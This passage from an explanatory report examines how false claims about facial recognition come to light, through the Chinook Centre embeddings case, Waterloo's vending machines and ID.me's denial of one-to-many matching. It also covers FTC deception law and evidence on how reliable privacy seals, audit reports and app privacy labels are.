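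Frankovitz had the data by the time of his second report. He found 1,503 records of men aged 38 to 53 at Chinook Centre on the days of Kieres's visit, and suggested that filtering by time of day and directory would reduce the number further. Zhang replied that the number made no difference, because even a single record might belong to someone else and none had a name attached.

Zhang is right that no record carries a name, but the number of records affects how often a search returns the wrong record. Suppose that one stranger in 100,000 has an embedding closer to Kieres's photograph than Kieres's own record is. Among 5,061,324 records there would be about 50 such strangers, so the closest record would almost certainly be the wrong one. Among 1,503 records there would usually be none. By the judge's account, neither expert compared Kieres's photographs with only those 1,503 records.

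Zhang told the court that it was impossible to recover a face from its embedding. Han and colleagues later generated matching faces from embeddings, which makes that claim doubtful. Their experiments used other recognition models, so they don't prove that an attacker could have done the same with Mappedin's data.

Only Zhang's evidence remained on the point, and the judge found no basis in fact for the allegation that the cameras had recorded facial images or that the software had created biometric information about the shoppers. She also found that people had no way to show they belonged to the class, and she found no evidence of demonstrable harm.

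Mach (2026), in *BCCA*, reported that the province's Court of Appeal dismissed the shoppers' appeal on 21 August 2026, partly because they had not challenged the finding that a class action was the wrong procedure. Booth (2026), in a law firm's summary titled *BC Court Of Appeal*, adds that the judges left the ruling on the commissioners' report in place. Theodore Charney, a lawyer for the shoppers, told Mach that the court nevertheless seemed to have considered the report.

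The judge was deciding whether the lawsuit could go ahead as a class action, so her ruling does not prove that the commissioners were wrong. She noted that only a trial could settle whether the software had used facial recognition to create the embeddings. The proposed class included people who had used the directories on the three calibration days. Cadillac Fairview had told the regulators that those days produced video, but the judge could not use the report containing that admission as proof. After the appeal, one of the company's lawyers, Kirsten Thompson, repeated that there was "simply no basis in fact" for the claim that Cadillac Fairview had recorded facial images. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the test videos, unless she meant the software's normal operation or was distinguishing Cadillac Fairview from Mappedin.

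### Waterloo: a vending machine crashes

In February 2024, Lucas Di Pietro, a student at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, noticed an error message on a snack machine showing that a program named "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App" had crashed. He posted a picture on Reddit, and other students began to investigate.

Singh's article *Meet the students who broke the vending machine story*, published by the university, describes how students checked the machines. One student turned off the lights around a machine, shone a phone torch at a small hole in its front, and saw a lens-like reflection. The student found the same hole on other machines, then taped over one to see whether the machine still detected somebody walking up to it. The result convinced the student that the hole contained a camera. Another student found the manufacturer's sales brochures, which described the data the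 machines could collect about customers. River Stanley wrote the story for mathNEWS, a student publication.

These were good, cheap tests, although the tape test alone could not show that the machine had a camera. A machine that stops reacting when tape covers the hole was using the hole to detect people, but tape would also block a simple infrared motion sensor. The reflection and the brochures made a camera much more likely.

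The university removed all 29 machines in March 2024, after disabling the face software. Students also complained to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, which published its findings in *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025). The investigator, John Gayle, asked the university for written answers and documents, but he does not report examining a machine.

Three companies separated the university from the maker of the face software. In October 2023 the university signed an agreement with Adaria Vending Services, which installed the machines that December and kept them stocked. Adaria had bought or leased them from MARS, the confectionery company. MARS had contracted with Invenda to make them, and Invenda had installed face software from another company. The university had no contract with MARS or Invenda, and it told the regulator that it had not known about the face software.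 It had skipped its usual privacy review when buying the service.

### Three letters about the machines

The university argued that the optical sensor in the machines had too low a resolution to count as a camera or to produce an identifiable picture. It added that the software detected faces without recognising them, deleted each image after a few milliseconds, and produced only anonymous data. It supported these claims with three documents from its suppliers.

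A director of Adaria certified that the company did not possess or control any biometric information from the machines, including images of faces. This could have been true even if the machines had photographed every customer and sent the pictures to Invenda.

MARS went further and wrote that the machines did not have the "capability to capture, retain or transmit imagery". This claim covers the hardware as well as the software, and it is much stronger than the university needed.

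Invenda, which made the machines, worded its claims more carefully. It warranted that the software processed "digital image maps" from the sensor locally and in real time, without storing them "on permanent memory mediums" or sending them over the internet. It also wrote that the software could not identify anyone.

The letters from MARS and Invenda can't both be right. A sensor that can't capture imagery can't supply image maps for the software to process, and Invenda's letter even mentions a video stream. Comparing the letters is enough to notice this contradiction, without a machine or a manual. Invenda's phrase "permanent memory" also leaves open whether images are held in temporary memory, which turned out to be the important question.

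### How the manuals answered the claim that it was not a camera

According to the manuals for the sensor and the face software, which the university supplied, the sensor delivered a continuous video stream and the software searched every frame for faces and people. When it found a face, it captured the image, extracted the facial features and estimated the person's age and gender. Gayle concluded that a device which continuously takes in pictures of faces and passes them to software is a camera in purpose and effect, whatever the supplier calls it.

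He also checked the claim about resolution. The university had told him that the sensors produced images of 1280 by 720 or 640 by 480 pixels. He cited a review of forensic face comparison that put the bare minimum for identifying an unknown face seen from the front at 20 pixels across, and a camera maker's guide that gave the same figure. He noted that the machines' images were at least 640 pixels wide.

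The 640 pixels are the width of the whole picture, while 20 pixels is the width of one face in it, so the two can't be compared directly. If the lens has a 60-degree view and a face is 16 centimetres wide, the picture covers a width of about 1.15 metres at a distance of one metre, so the face is 640 × 0.16 ÷ 1.15, or about 89 pixels wide. It would shrink to 20 pixels at about 4.4 metres. With a 90-degree lens, a face one metre away would still be about 51 pixels wide. A customer choosing a snack stands closer than one metre, so the lower resolution was enough to produce an identifiable picture.

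Gayle pointed out that conditions were good as well. The machines stood indoors in places that were probably well lit, the sensors did not move, and customers came close to them.

The manuals also contained a sample of the face image that the software took as input, which Gayle described as photographic in quality and clearly showing a person's identifiable features. The sample alone would be modest evidence, because a picture in a manual may be an illustration that did not come from a machine on campus. Together with the resolution, it is convincing because it shows that the software's makers expected to receive recognisable faces.

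The claim that the software worked entirely in real time was also wrong. To count people, the software compared each video frame with the one before, so it had to keep some frames in memory. The university had accepted that images lasted a few milliseconds, and Gayle found that this was long enough to count as collection. Under the Ontario law that applied, an institution can collect information without recording it.

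### What the Waterloo report did and did not refute

Gayle rejected the university's claims that the sensor was not a camera and that no personal information was collected. His findings also contradict MARS's claim that the machines could not capture imagery.

They do not contradict the claim that the machines kept no images. Gayle found no evidence that the suppliers had retained or used any personal information beyond the first, temporary capture. He also did not find that the machines matched faces to particular people. He calls the technology "face detection", which in his report includes estimating age and gender. According to the manuals, the software made these estimates by comparing a customer's features with hundreds of thousands of faces in a software library. This was facial analysis rather than face identification, because the output was only an age and a gender.

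The name "FacialRecognition.App" suggested that the program recognized faces, but the university explained that it was Invenda's own component for receiving data from audience-measurement software and turning it into statistics. At Chinook Centre, the word "FaceEncoder" did refer to a step that made embeddings. In both cases, the name on the screen gave people a good reason to investigate, but only the records or the manuals could show what the program did.

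The university told the regulator that nobody could match the payment data to the machine's other records, but this assurance rests on weaker evidence than the others in the report. When somebody bought a snack, the machine recorded the time, the estimated age and gender, and the number of people present. A separate payment record contained the time, the amount and whether the payment had succeeded. Both kinds of record went to Invenda's cloud service, and if the clocks agreed, someone with access to both could probably have paired them by time. Someone with copies of the two sets of records could have tested this quickly. Linking a purchase to a person would still have required the card details, which the university said Adaria did not store.

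The absence of stored images shows only how the maker's software normally behaves. Diogo Barradas, a computer security professor at Waterloo, accepted Invenda's distinction between detecting people and recognising them, but told Singh that images could leave a misconfigured or hacked machine and be used for surveillance. The regulator found no sign that this had happened.

### The wrong supplier

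The Waterloo report that the regulator published in June 2025 named the wrong supplier for the face software because the university had misidentified it. After publication, the company it had named told the regulator that the machines did not use its product. The regulator checked with the university, received the correct information, and issued a revised report on 27 August 2025.

The findings stayed the same, but some of the technical facts changed, and accounts of the earlier version had already been published. Imprint's *Information watchdog addresses UW responsibility in vending machine privacy violations* (2025), an article in Waterloo's student newspaper from nine days before the revision, reported that the machines converted pictures of users into greyscale maps. The revised report instead describes the software as extracting facial features from captured images. The August version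 is therefore the one to cite as evidence of how such machines work.

The mistake also shows that the regulator had no independent way to identify the software. An examiner with a single machine could have read the software's name and version from the machine's storage. Gayle took the error as further evidence that the university did not know what it had bought.

The revised report also discusses the British Columbia judgment of May 2025. Gayle argued that the judgment did not contradict the report's findings, although it seemed to at first sight. Cadillac Fairview's own expert had told the court that the software takes images of faces, so in Gayle's view the judge could only have meant that the software made no permanent recording. He also noted that her finding about personal information concerned the stored numbers, not the momentary images, and that she was not deciding the merits of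 the case.

His reading is persuasive about the images, but it does not settle whether stored embeddings are personal information. The three commissioners and the judge reached opposite conclusions on that question from different evidence. The question did not arise at Waterloo because Gayle found no stored embeddings. A company that promises to collect "no personal information" may be relying on the judge's view of embeddings, so a checker will learn more by asking whether the system computes them, where it keeps them and for how long.

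### Site visits and written answers

In both investigations, the first written answer about the software was incomplete or wrong. Cadillac Fairview named Rude Carnie but left out FaceNet, and the University of Waterloo named a company whose product was not in the machines. The mall investigators found the omission in files they had copied from a directory. The Ontario regulator learned that its report named the wrong company only because that company complained.

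Both organisations may have answered honestly. They were describing software that someone else had supplied, and each knew less about it than its confident answers suggested. Asking them more questions might not have helped. Cadillac Fairview said it did not know that the embeddings existed, and even Mappedin could not explain them.

Investigators also used site visits to test claims unrelated to software. Cadillac Fairview's door stickers directed shoppers to guest services for a copy of the privacy policy. When an investigator asked for one at the Toronto Eaton Centre, the employee was confused and did not have it. On a second visit, after some prompting, the employee printed a shorter privacy statement instead.

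Written answers can also lead investigators to believe that a system does more than it does. The commissioners examined how Cadillac Fairview used its Wi-Fi networks to locate shoppers' phones. From the written evidence, they at first concluded that the company was linking phones' positions inside a mall to named Wi-Fi accounts. After reading the preliminary report, Cadillac Fairview explained that it recorded only which mall an account holder was in, and its Wi-Fi supplier, Aislelabs, confirmed this. Aislelabs offered the more detailed linking but had not activated it for Cadillac Fairview. The commissioners accepted the correction and dismissed that part of the case.

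The correction may well have been right, but it was weaker evidence than the commissioners had about the faces. They list visits to Cadillac Fairview, Mappedin and one mall, but none to Aislelabs. To check the answer about phones as thoroughly as the one about faces, they would have needed to examine Aislelabs' settings and a sample of its stored records.

The investigations also depended on what data remained. Mappedin's neglected server put shoppers at risk, but investigators could count the embeddings only because of it. At Waterloo, the university moved quickly to switch off the software and remove the machines, and Invenda gave assurances that it had permanently deleted all the collected data. That was the right outcome for the students, but it meant that nobody could later check whether Invenda had described the data accurately. An institution in the same position could ask an independent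 examiner to copy the storage of one or two machines, and a sample of the supplier's records, before anyone deletes them.

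## False statements exposed by staff, records and enforcement

If Cadillac Fairview did not know about its supplier's database of face embeddings, nobody at the company could have corrected its denial. By contrast, some staff at ID.me, an American company that checks people's identities online for government agencies, knew that its public statements about facial recognition were wrong. One of them objected in writing, and the chief executive withdrew the statements the next day.

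### The denial

To open an ID.me account, a person typically uploads a picture of a driving licence or passport and takes a selfie, and software checks whether the two faces match, which is called one-to-one matching. In April 2022 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) counted ten federal agencies and 30 state governments among the company's clients. One was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, whose plan to require ID.me accounts for some online services caused an outcry in January 2022.

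ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, answered the company's critics in a statement reproduced in Biometric Update's *ID.me founder defends claims, growing use of its biometric verification*. He compared the company's matching to unlocking a phone with a selfie and said it "does not use 1:many facial recognition, which is more complex and problematic". Axios' *IRS face recognition program raises hackles* (2022) reports that he also contrasted matching a face to a known document with trying to pick a face out of a crowd.

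ID.me had been running one-to-many searches since February 2021. It compared each new applicant's selfie with those earlier users had uploaded, to catch people opening accounts under several names. The company later said that 20,901,406 accounts had gone through this check by 25 January 2022.

### The engineer's message

CyberScoop's *ID.me CEO backtracks on claims company doesn’t use powerful facial recognition tech* quotes a message that an ID.me engineer posted in an internal Slack channel that same Tuesday. The engineer wrote that the company could turn off the face search and lose a useful tool against fraud, or change its public position, but that it was bound to get into trouble if it kept "doing one thing and saying another". The engineer also mentioned a meeting on 19 January at which the company and the IRS had explicitly discussed using Amazon's face software for one-to-many search.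 The IRS could therefore contradict the company.

Hall admitted on LinkedIn on the Wednesday that ID.me used one-to-many search. He apologised the same day, telling Axios "My intent is never to mislead" (*ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition*). The timing suggests that pressure from staff was a major reason for the reversal, though Hall may also have worried about how the IRS would react. It isn't clear whether the engineer or someone else gave the messages to CyberScoop.

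Outsiders would have struggled to detect the search. It ran on servers that received every selfie anyway, so network traffic would probably not have revealed it. The obvious behavioural test, enrolling one person under two names, is identity fraud. The company's list of suppliers would not have helped either, because it named Paravision and iProov as the biometric partners, while the search ran on Amazon's Rekognition. CyberScoop could not find Rekognition in the company's recent white paper.

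### A search under another name

ID.me's government clients had the relevant documents all along. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained records from Oregon's employment department and shared them with CyberScoop, which reported on them in *Documents shed light on ID.me's messaging to states about powerful facial recognition*. In a February 2021 memo, ID.me announced "Duplicate Face Detection" and called it a major breakthrough in fraud prevention. None of the records the ACLU obtained described it as facial recognition or as one-to-many. The word "detection" suggested a less intrusive function than recognition.

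In July 2021, five months after the launch, ID.me emailed the Oregon department about a CNN article. The company warned that one-to-many matching "introduces a higher probability of error" but did not mention that it was doing such matching itself. In another document for state clients, ID.me called it "deeply irresponsible" of the media to confuse one-to-one and one-to-many matching.

A spokesperson for the Oregon department told CyberScoop that the department had understood from conversations with ID.me that the company did not use one-to-many matching, and then referred the reporter to the company's information about Duplicate Face Detection. The department apparently had a description of the search but did not recognise it as one-to-many matching. Anyone who had requested these records in the summer of 2021 and read what the function did, not just its name, could have refuted the denial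 six months before Hall withdrew it. The ACLU's records came out only after his withdrawal.

Other states seem not to have checked very closely. When CyberScoop asked Texas and Louisiana how they had vetted the system, both cited ID.me's adherence to federal digital identity guidelines. Those guidelines cover how to prove that applicants are who they claim to be, and a company can follow them while also searching every applicant's face against millions of others.

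### The company's defence

Hall mainly argued that the search was a separate fraud check. He wrote that it ran once, during enrolment, and was "not tied to identity verification". In a June 2022 letter to two House committees, a lawyer for ID.me (2022) added that the software flagged about eight users in 10,000, that a human reviewer looked at each case, and that the company refused an account only if a trained employee could not verify the person's documents. If each of the 20.9 million accounts came from one attempt, the software would have flagged about 16,700 people.

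Some of this defence is persuasive. Criminals were stealing unemployment payments under other people's names, and comparing faces across accounts is a sensible way to catch somebody who has opened ten of them. The rate of flags was also low for a search of this size. But ID.me had denied using one-to-many matching at all, with no exception for fraud checks. It could truthfully have said, "We verify your identity by one-to-one matching." Olga Akselrod, an ACLU lawyer, also rejected the distinction between verifying identities and checking for fraud, arguing that the whole purpose of verification is to detect fraud.

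Hall added that the search did not block legitimate users. That was probably true of most of them eventually, but a flagged user could face a long delay. The company offered flagged users it cleared other ways to verify themselves, including a video call with its staff. In April 2021, average waits for these calls were four hours or more in 14 of 21 states, according to the company's own data.

ID.me also argued that describing its methods would help criminals avoid them. That is a fair reason to decline to discuss its fraud checks, but it doesn't excuse a false statement. After January 2022, the company described the search openly. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, quotes the company as stating on its blog that it used one-to-one matching to verify identity and one-to-many matching to detect fraud. The secrecy can't have been essential if the company could publish that and keep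 the tool.

The company's last argument was that it had told its government clients about the one-to-many matching. This seems to be largely true for the IRS. The company says it sent the agency detailed descriptions from March 2021, and that IRS officials later asked why its public statements stressed one-to-one matching when they knew about the one-to-many kind. This account comes from the company's lawyer, but it accompanied 1,720 pages of documents that congressional staff could check it against, and it fits the engineer's message. For Oregon, the claim is true only in the sense that the department received a description of the matching under another name.

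The lawyer's letter also shows how much an answer can depend on the wording of the question. IRS officials asked whether the company tried to verify users' identities against existing databases of images, and it "correctly responded that it does not". The answer was accurate because the search was for fraud and used photographs from ID.me's own users. A better question would have been whether the company ever compares one user's face with another's, for any purpose.

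### What happened to ID.me

On 7 February 2022 the IRS announced that it would no longer require facial recognition. It kept using the company ID.me but made the selfie optional, as Krebs on Security (2022) reported. Some people misunderstood the announcement. EPIC, a privacy group, wrote that the IRS had dropped its plan to use ID.me, and House Democrats made a similar statement that November.

In the June 2022 letter, the company listed nine agencies that had negotiated changes. Six of them, including the IRS and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had the face search suspended, though for three of them the suspension covered only people who verified themselves in a supervised remote session. Oregon was not among the six, but it got the company to delete selfies within 24 hours for people who had verified their identities. This may have had much the same effect, unless the company kept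 the embeddings.

In a letter dated 18 May 2022, four Democratic senators asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate whether ID.me's denials broke the law on deceptive business practices (U.S. Senate, 2022). They traced the denials back to at least June 2021. ID.me's reply was mostly about its record of stopping fraud, and said the company looked forward to clearing up "any misunderstandings". The FTC does not appear to have announced any action. It usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the matter and dropped it, or never started.

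The House investigation ended with a press release, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), which did not mention the one-to-many denial but did test two other statements by the company. ID.me told the IRS in April 2021 that waits for video calls were about two hours, which its own data contradicted. Hall also claimed that fraudsters took more than $400 billion in unemployment payments, but the company could not supply a method for the figure. One of the estimates it cited in support, from the Heritage Foundation, relied on ID.me's own number. A checker who finds two sources that agree should make sure that one did not copy the other.

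The scandal did little lasting harm to the business. By April 2025 the IRS had committed $234.7 million to ID.me's services, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025). In late December 2025 the Treasury awarded the company an agreement worth $1 billion over about five years (Biometric Update, *US Treasury awards ID.me $1B five-year contract*). *Identity Crisis* (Kuttner, 2026), an article critical of the company, puts the number of ID.me accounts at about 156 million.

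The IRS has improved its oversight of ID.me. It now orders the company to delete face data within 24 to 48 hours and to supply proof, and IRS staff have visited a company office to review the deletion code. But GAO found that the IRS had not listed ID.me's software in its artificial intelligence inventory, so people who checked it would not learn that the agency relied on face matching.

The face search may now return openly. In May 2026 the IRS was considering letting ID.me keep face data for as long as an account is active and for up to 36 months after the account is deleted. According to Biometric Update's *IRS proposal could turn taxpayer facial verification into long-term fraud database*, the plan appears to involve one-to-many matching. If the IRS adopts it, anyone who relied on the promise of quick deletion will need to check the new terms.

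### A government service that claimed too much

Public bodies can also mislead people about biometrics, sometimes by implying that they check faces when they don't. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service. For remote applicants at the middle level of assurance, federal standards require a biometric comparison, such as matching a selfie with an identity document. According to GAO, GSA's inspector general reported in March 2023 that Login.gov did not meet the requirements for that level. GSA had known this and misled its client agencies by not telling them.

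In January 2020, three years before the inspector general's report, the IRS compared Login.gov with the standard and found that the service did not meet it. Any other client could have done the same. Login.gov gained its certification in October 2024.

### When a false statement breaks the law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are behaving reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive, so Hall's assurance that he never meant to mislead would not have been a defence.

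The FTC also considers a statement's overall impression, so a literally true statement can be deceptive if it leaves out something important. A company that sold a speech-transcribing device as one that "does not record audio" would take a considerable legal risk.

ID.me's denial seems to satisfy the first part of the test easily, but its materiality is more arguable. People who needed unemployment payments often had to use the service whatever its website said, so the company could have argued that the denial changed nobody's decision. But the senators argued in their letter that the denials may also have influenced the officials who chose ID.me over other suppliers. The FTC also generally presumes that an explicit claim in a company's publicity is material, since the company would otherwise have little reason to make it.

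The FTC's authority under this law generally does not extend to government bodies or most non-profit organisations, so it would be hard for the agency to act on a web page from a public university, a police department or a private non-profit university like MIT. It can act against the company that sold them the cameras, or against a shop that makes misleading claims about its own cameras. It can therefore punish a supplier for misleading a university more easily than it can punish the university for repeating the claim to its students.

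The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically negotiates an order, and the company risks fines if it later breaks that order. Most cases settle, and in those cases the FTC's account remains an allegation that no court has tested.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, had deceived consumers about its use of facial recognition and how long it kept their photos. Customers could not check either claim because both concerned what happened on the company's own servers.

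The FTC's most relevant recent case involved an allegedly false claim to be listening. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The agency alleged that the firms had made false claims to customers about what the service offered, and they agreed to pay $930,000 in total. If a supplier's brochure advertises a function that the supplier's client denies using, the brochure may be the false statement.

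People can also sue, and a lawsuit that gets far enough can force a private company to hand over internal documents. The Canadian shoppers' case failed before trial. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) reports a case that accuses Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs. The accusation is unproven.

### The cases that nobody exposes

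Each of these cases is known because somebody exposed it, so the cases show how false statements come to light but not how common they are. Suppose 1,000 organisations publicly claim not to use facial recognition, and journalists, staff and regulators expose five of the claims as false. If these people exposed every false claim, 0.5 per cent of the claims are false. If they exposed only one in a hundred false claims, half of the claims are false.

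Whether a false claim is exposed also depends on how much attention the company gets. ID.me's denial went uncorrected for at least seven months, until the IRS plan made the company national news. A supplier with the same software and only a few small clients might never have attracted a reporter.

A hidden function is more likely to be revealed when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, and they act independently, a secret shared by 100 people has about a 63 per cent chance of coming out within the year, compared with 3 per cent for a secret shared by three. The absence of leaks is therefore modest evidence for the denials of a large company with many engineers, but almost worthless as evidence for those of a campus where three administrators can switch on face matching.

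Leaks also expose some kinds of falsehood more than others. Employees can object only to statements they know are false, so sincere mistakes like Cadillac Fairview's tend to stay hidden until an investigator copies the files. Blunt denials are easier to disprove than vague ones. ID.me got into trouble partly because its statement was so clear, and a more evasive company might have escaped. True claims rarely make the news because few editors would consider them a story.

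Investigators could in principle estimate the total number of false claims from the overlap between two routes of exposure, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose that leaks reveal 12 false claims, records requests reveal 10, and three claims appear in both groups. Records requests have then found a quarter of the leaked cases. If they also found a quarter of all false claims, there are about 40, of which 21 remain unknown. The method assumes that the two routes are independent, and they usually aren't. A leak prompts people to request records about the same company, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

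A better way to estimate how often such claims are false is to choose claims at random and check them all with equal care, whether or not anyone is suspicious. Researchers who tested smart televisions and smart speakers did something close to this by publishing the clean results along with the bad ones, though they did not choose the products at random. If an auditor checked 50 randomly chosen claims and found four false, the estimated rate would be 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 19 per cent. That range is wide, but exposed scandals cannot provide even an estimate this rough, however many there are.

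## Certificates, labels and how far people trust them

A university or shop can support its claims about its cameras with an assurance from someone else, such as a supplier's signed declaration, an audit report, a certificate, a product label or a test result. Most of these cover how well a company looks after data or how accurate its software is, so a supplier could hold nearly all of them and still sell a system that matches faces. Researchers have checked some kinds of assurance in large numbers, which gives an estimate of how often they are wrong.

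### Who checks, who pays and what is in scope

| Assurance | Who checks | Who pays | Scope | Can it show that a function is absent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own declaration | Nobody outside the supplier | The supplier, very little | Whatever the supplier writes | It can assert it, without evidence |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The audited company | Controls that protect customers' data | No, but it can support a claim about who may change settings |
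| ISO 27001 or 27701 certificate | A certification body | The certified organisation | How the organisation manages security (27001) or personal data (27701) | No |
| Product "nutrition label" | Usually nobody outside the maker | The maker | The questions on the form | Only if the form asks, and then on the maker's word |
| NIST face recognition test | NIST | NIST, since developers enter free | Accuracy of a matching algorithm | No, but an entry shows that the developer has one |

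The supplier's declaration is the only one that normally addresses the question directly, as the letters about Waterloo's snack machines did.

For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its own system and hires an accounting firm to test the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add other subjects, including privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. If a camera company's description says that only two administrators can turn on face matching, and only after a signed request, a Type II auditor would probably compare a sample of changes with the requests behind them. That would be decent evidence that the company followed its rule. But auditors work from the company's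 description and don't normally search the software for functions that the description leaves out. If the customer runs the cameras on its own servers, the company's report may not cover the settings. The public rarely sees these reports because companies usually show them only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

An ISO 27001 certificate means that an outside auditor found a working system for managing information security, in which the organisation lists its risks, chooses controls and checks that staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Its scope may be a single office or product, so a buyer should check that it includes the camera service. ISO 27701 covers the management of personal data in a similar way. Its auditors would expect an inventory of the personal data a company holds, and preparing one might have led Mappedin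 to its forgotten embeddings. An auditor who worked only from the inventory would still miss a database that nobody had listed.

NIST uses its own photograph collections to test facial recognition algorithms that developers submit, and it publishes the error rates. A good score is evidence that an algorithm matches faces accurately, but it doesn't show whether a particular surveillance system uses facial recognition. The results can still help a checker identify camera makers that have face-matching software. A maker's absence from the results means little, because submission is voluntary and a maker can license another company's algorithm.

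Labels are the newest of these assurances in the security industry. Motorola Solutions (2025) introduced "AI nutrition labels" that list the type of AI in a product, its purpose, who owns the data and what human controls exist. The announcement does not mention any outside check of the labels. A label with those four headings might not tell a customer whether a sensor such as the Halo contains a microphone.

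Researchers have proposed labels that list a smart device's sensors. Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, note that Google did not tell buyers its Nest Secure home alarm hub contained a microphone. A compulsory list of sensors would have forced Google either to disclose the microphone or to make a false statement.

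### A privacy seal and the websites that bought it

The best-known study of an assurance scheme is now mostly of historical interest. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined TRUSTe, an American company that certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. It compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a security firm whose advisory board Edelman sat on. SiteAdvisor's programs visited about half a million popular sites, gave each sign-up form its own email address to see how much junk mail came back, and installed each site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware.

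SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites (5.4 per cent) untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of 528,457 uncertified sites. Edelman checked whether certified sites failed more often only because they were more complex, and found that the difference remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

A seal should make a reader more confident in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In these data, 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. A reader who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

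Edelman's explanation was that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, charged them up to $7,999 a year, and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change anything. In 2004, TRUSTe investigated complaints about a company called Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold 7.2 million users' details, contrary to its privacy policy.

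BBBOnLine, a rival scheme that examined applicants in more detail, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy. The result is weak because there were so few failures, and none of Edelman's estimates for BBBOnLine was statistically significant. The detailed checks were also slow, and the scheme had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman was writing. It then closed to new applicants.

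TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. It could also have pointed out that Edelman measured junk mail and adware, which TRUSTe's rules mostly did not cover. Both of TRUSTe's figures describe what happened before certification, while the next problem concerned what happened afterwards.

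In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised between 2006 and January 2013. Edelman counted about 1,200 to 1,550 TRUSTe-certified sites a year from 2003 to 2006. If that number held, TRUSTe would have skipped roughly one recheck in ten, or fewer if its membership had grown. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. According to The New York Times' *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company gave up $200,000 in profits. The FTC (2015) then approved a final order that forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how it certifies companies.

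### Audit reports with the conclusions already written

SOC 2 reports came under similar suspicion in March 2026. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that it said would get companies through SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits quickly. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of producing fake evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions itself and sending clients to audit firms that approved whatever they received.

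The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by a company that itself sells compliance software, says an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found auditors' conclusions already filled in. Clients paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of several certifications, far less than established auditors charge.

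Delve disputes the allegations and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, blames standard industry templates for the similarities between reports. Templates would explain why hundreds of reports share the same sentences about passwords, but they would not easily explain a passing test result if it was in the draft before any auditor had run the test. The dispute therefore depends largely on when each conclusion was written and when the client supplied the evidence. The accuser is anonymous and Captain Compliance has a commercial interest, so the case is best treated as a serious allegation.

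Several clients, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, have announced that they are moving to rival platforms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on flawed certifications may be the ones that face liability. A school or city that receives a SOC 2 report from a camera supplier can at least look up the accounting firm with the state licensing board and ask the firm whether it did the work.

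### How often app labels are wrong

Much newer figures exist for phone apps. In December 2020, Apple began requiring developers to declare what data their apps collect, and Google introduced a similar form in 2022. Developers fill in these forms themselves. A researcher can download thousands of apps and compare each declaration with what the app does, which nobody can do with cameras on other people's buildings.

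*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) started 1,685 iPhone apps and recorded their first 30 seconds of traffic. *AVP-Inspect* built a device that imitates a mouse and keyboard, and used it to click through 324 Apple Vision Pro apps for up to 20 minutes each. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,611 Android apps from the Spanish store.

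Other teams compared the labels with the developers' own privacy policies, using language models to read the policies. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) covers popular games and other apps, and cites an earlier traffic study of nearly 5,000 Android apps. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) covers 6,051 Android apps.

| Study | Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
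| Kollnig and colleagues | "No data collected" labels with traffic | About 374 apps | 69% sent data to a known tracking domain at first start |
| Earlier study cited by Silva and colleagues | Labels with traffic | Nearly 5,000 apps | 81% misrepresented their practices |
| Moran and colleagues | Labels with traffic | 2,441 apps | 7.7% left out something the app sent |
| Moran and colleagues | Policies with traffic | 2,187 apps | 22.5% left out something the app sent |
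| *AVP-Inspect* | Labels, policies and a technical declaration to Apple with traffic | 324 apps | 58% had at least one violation |
| Silva and colleagues | Labels with policies | 7,770 games and 1,711 other apps | 53% of games and 61% of others disagreed |
| Khatun and Bello | Labels with policies | 6,051 apps | Over 90% had at least one mismatch |

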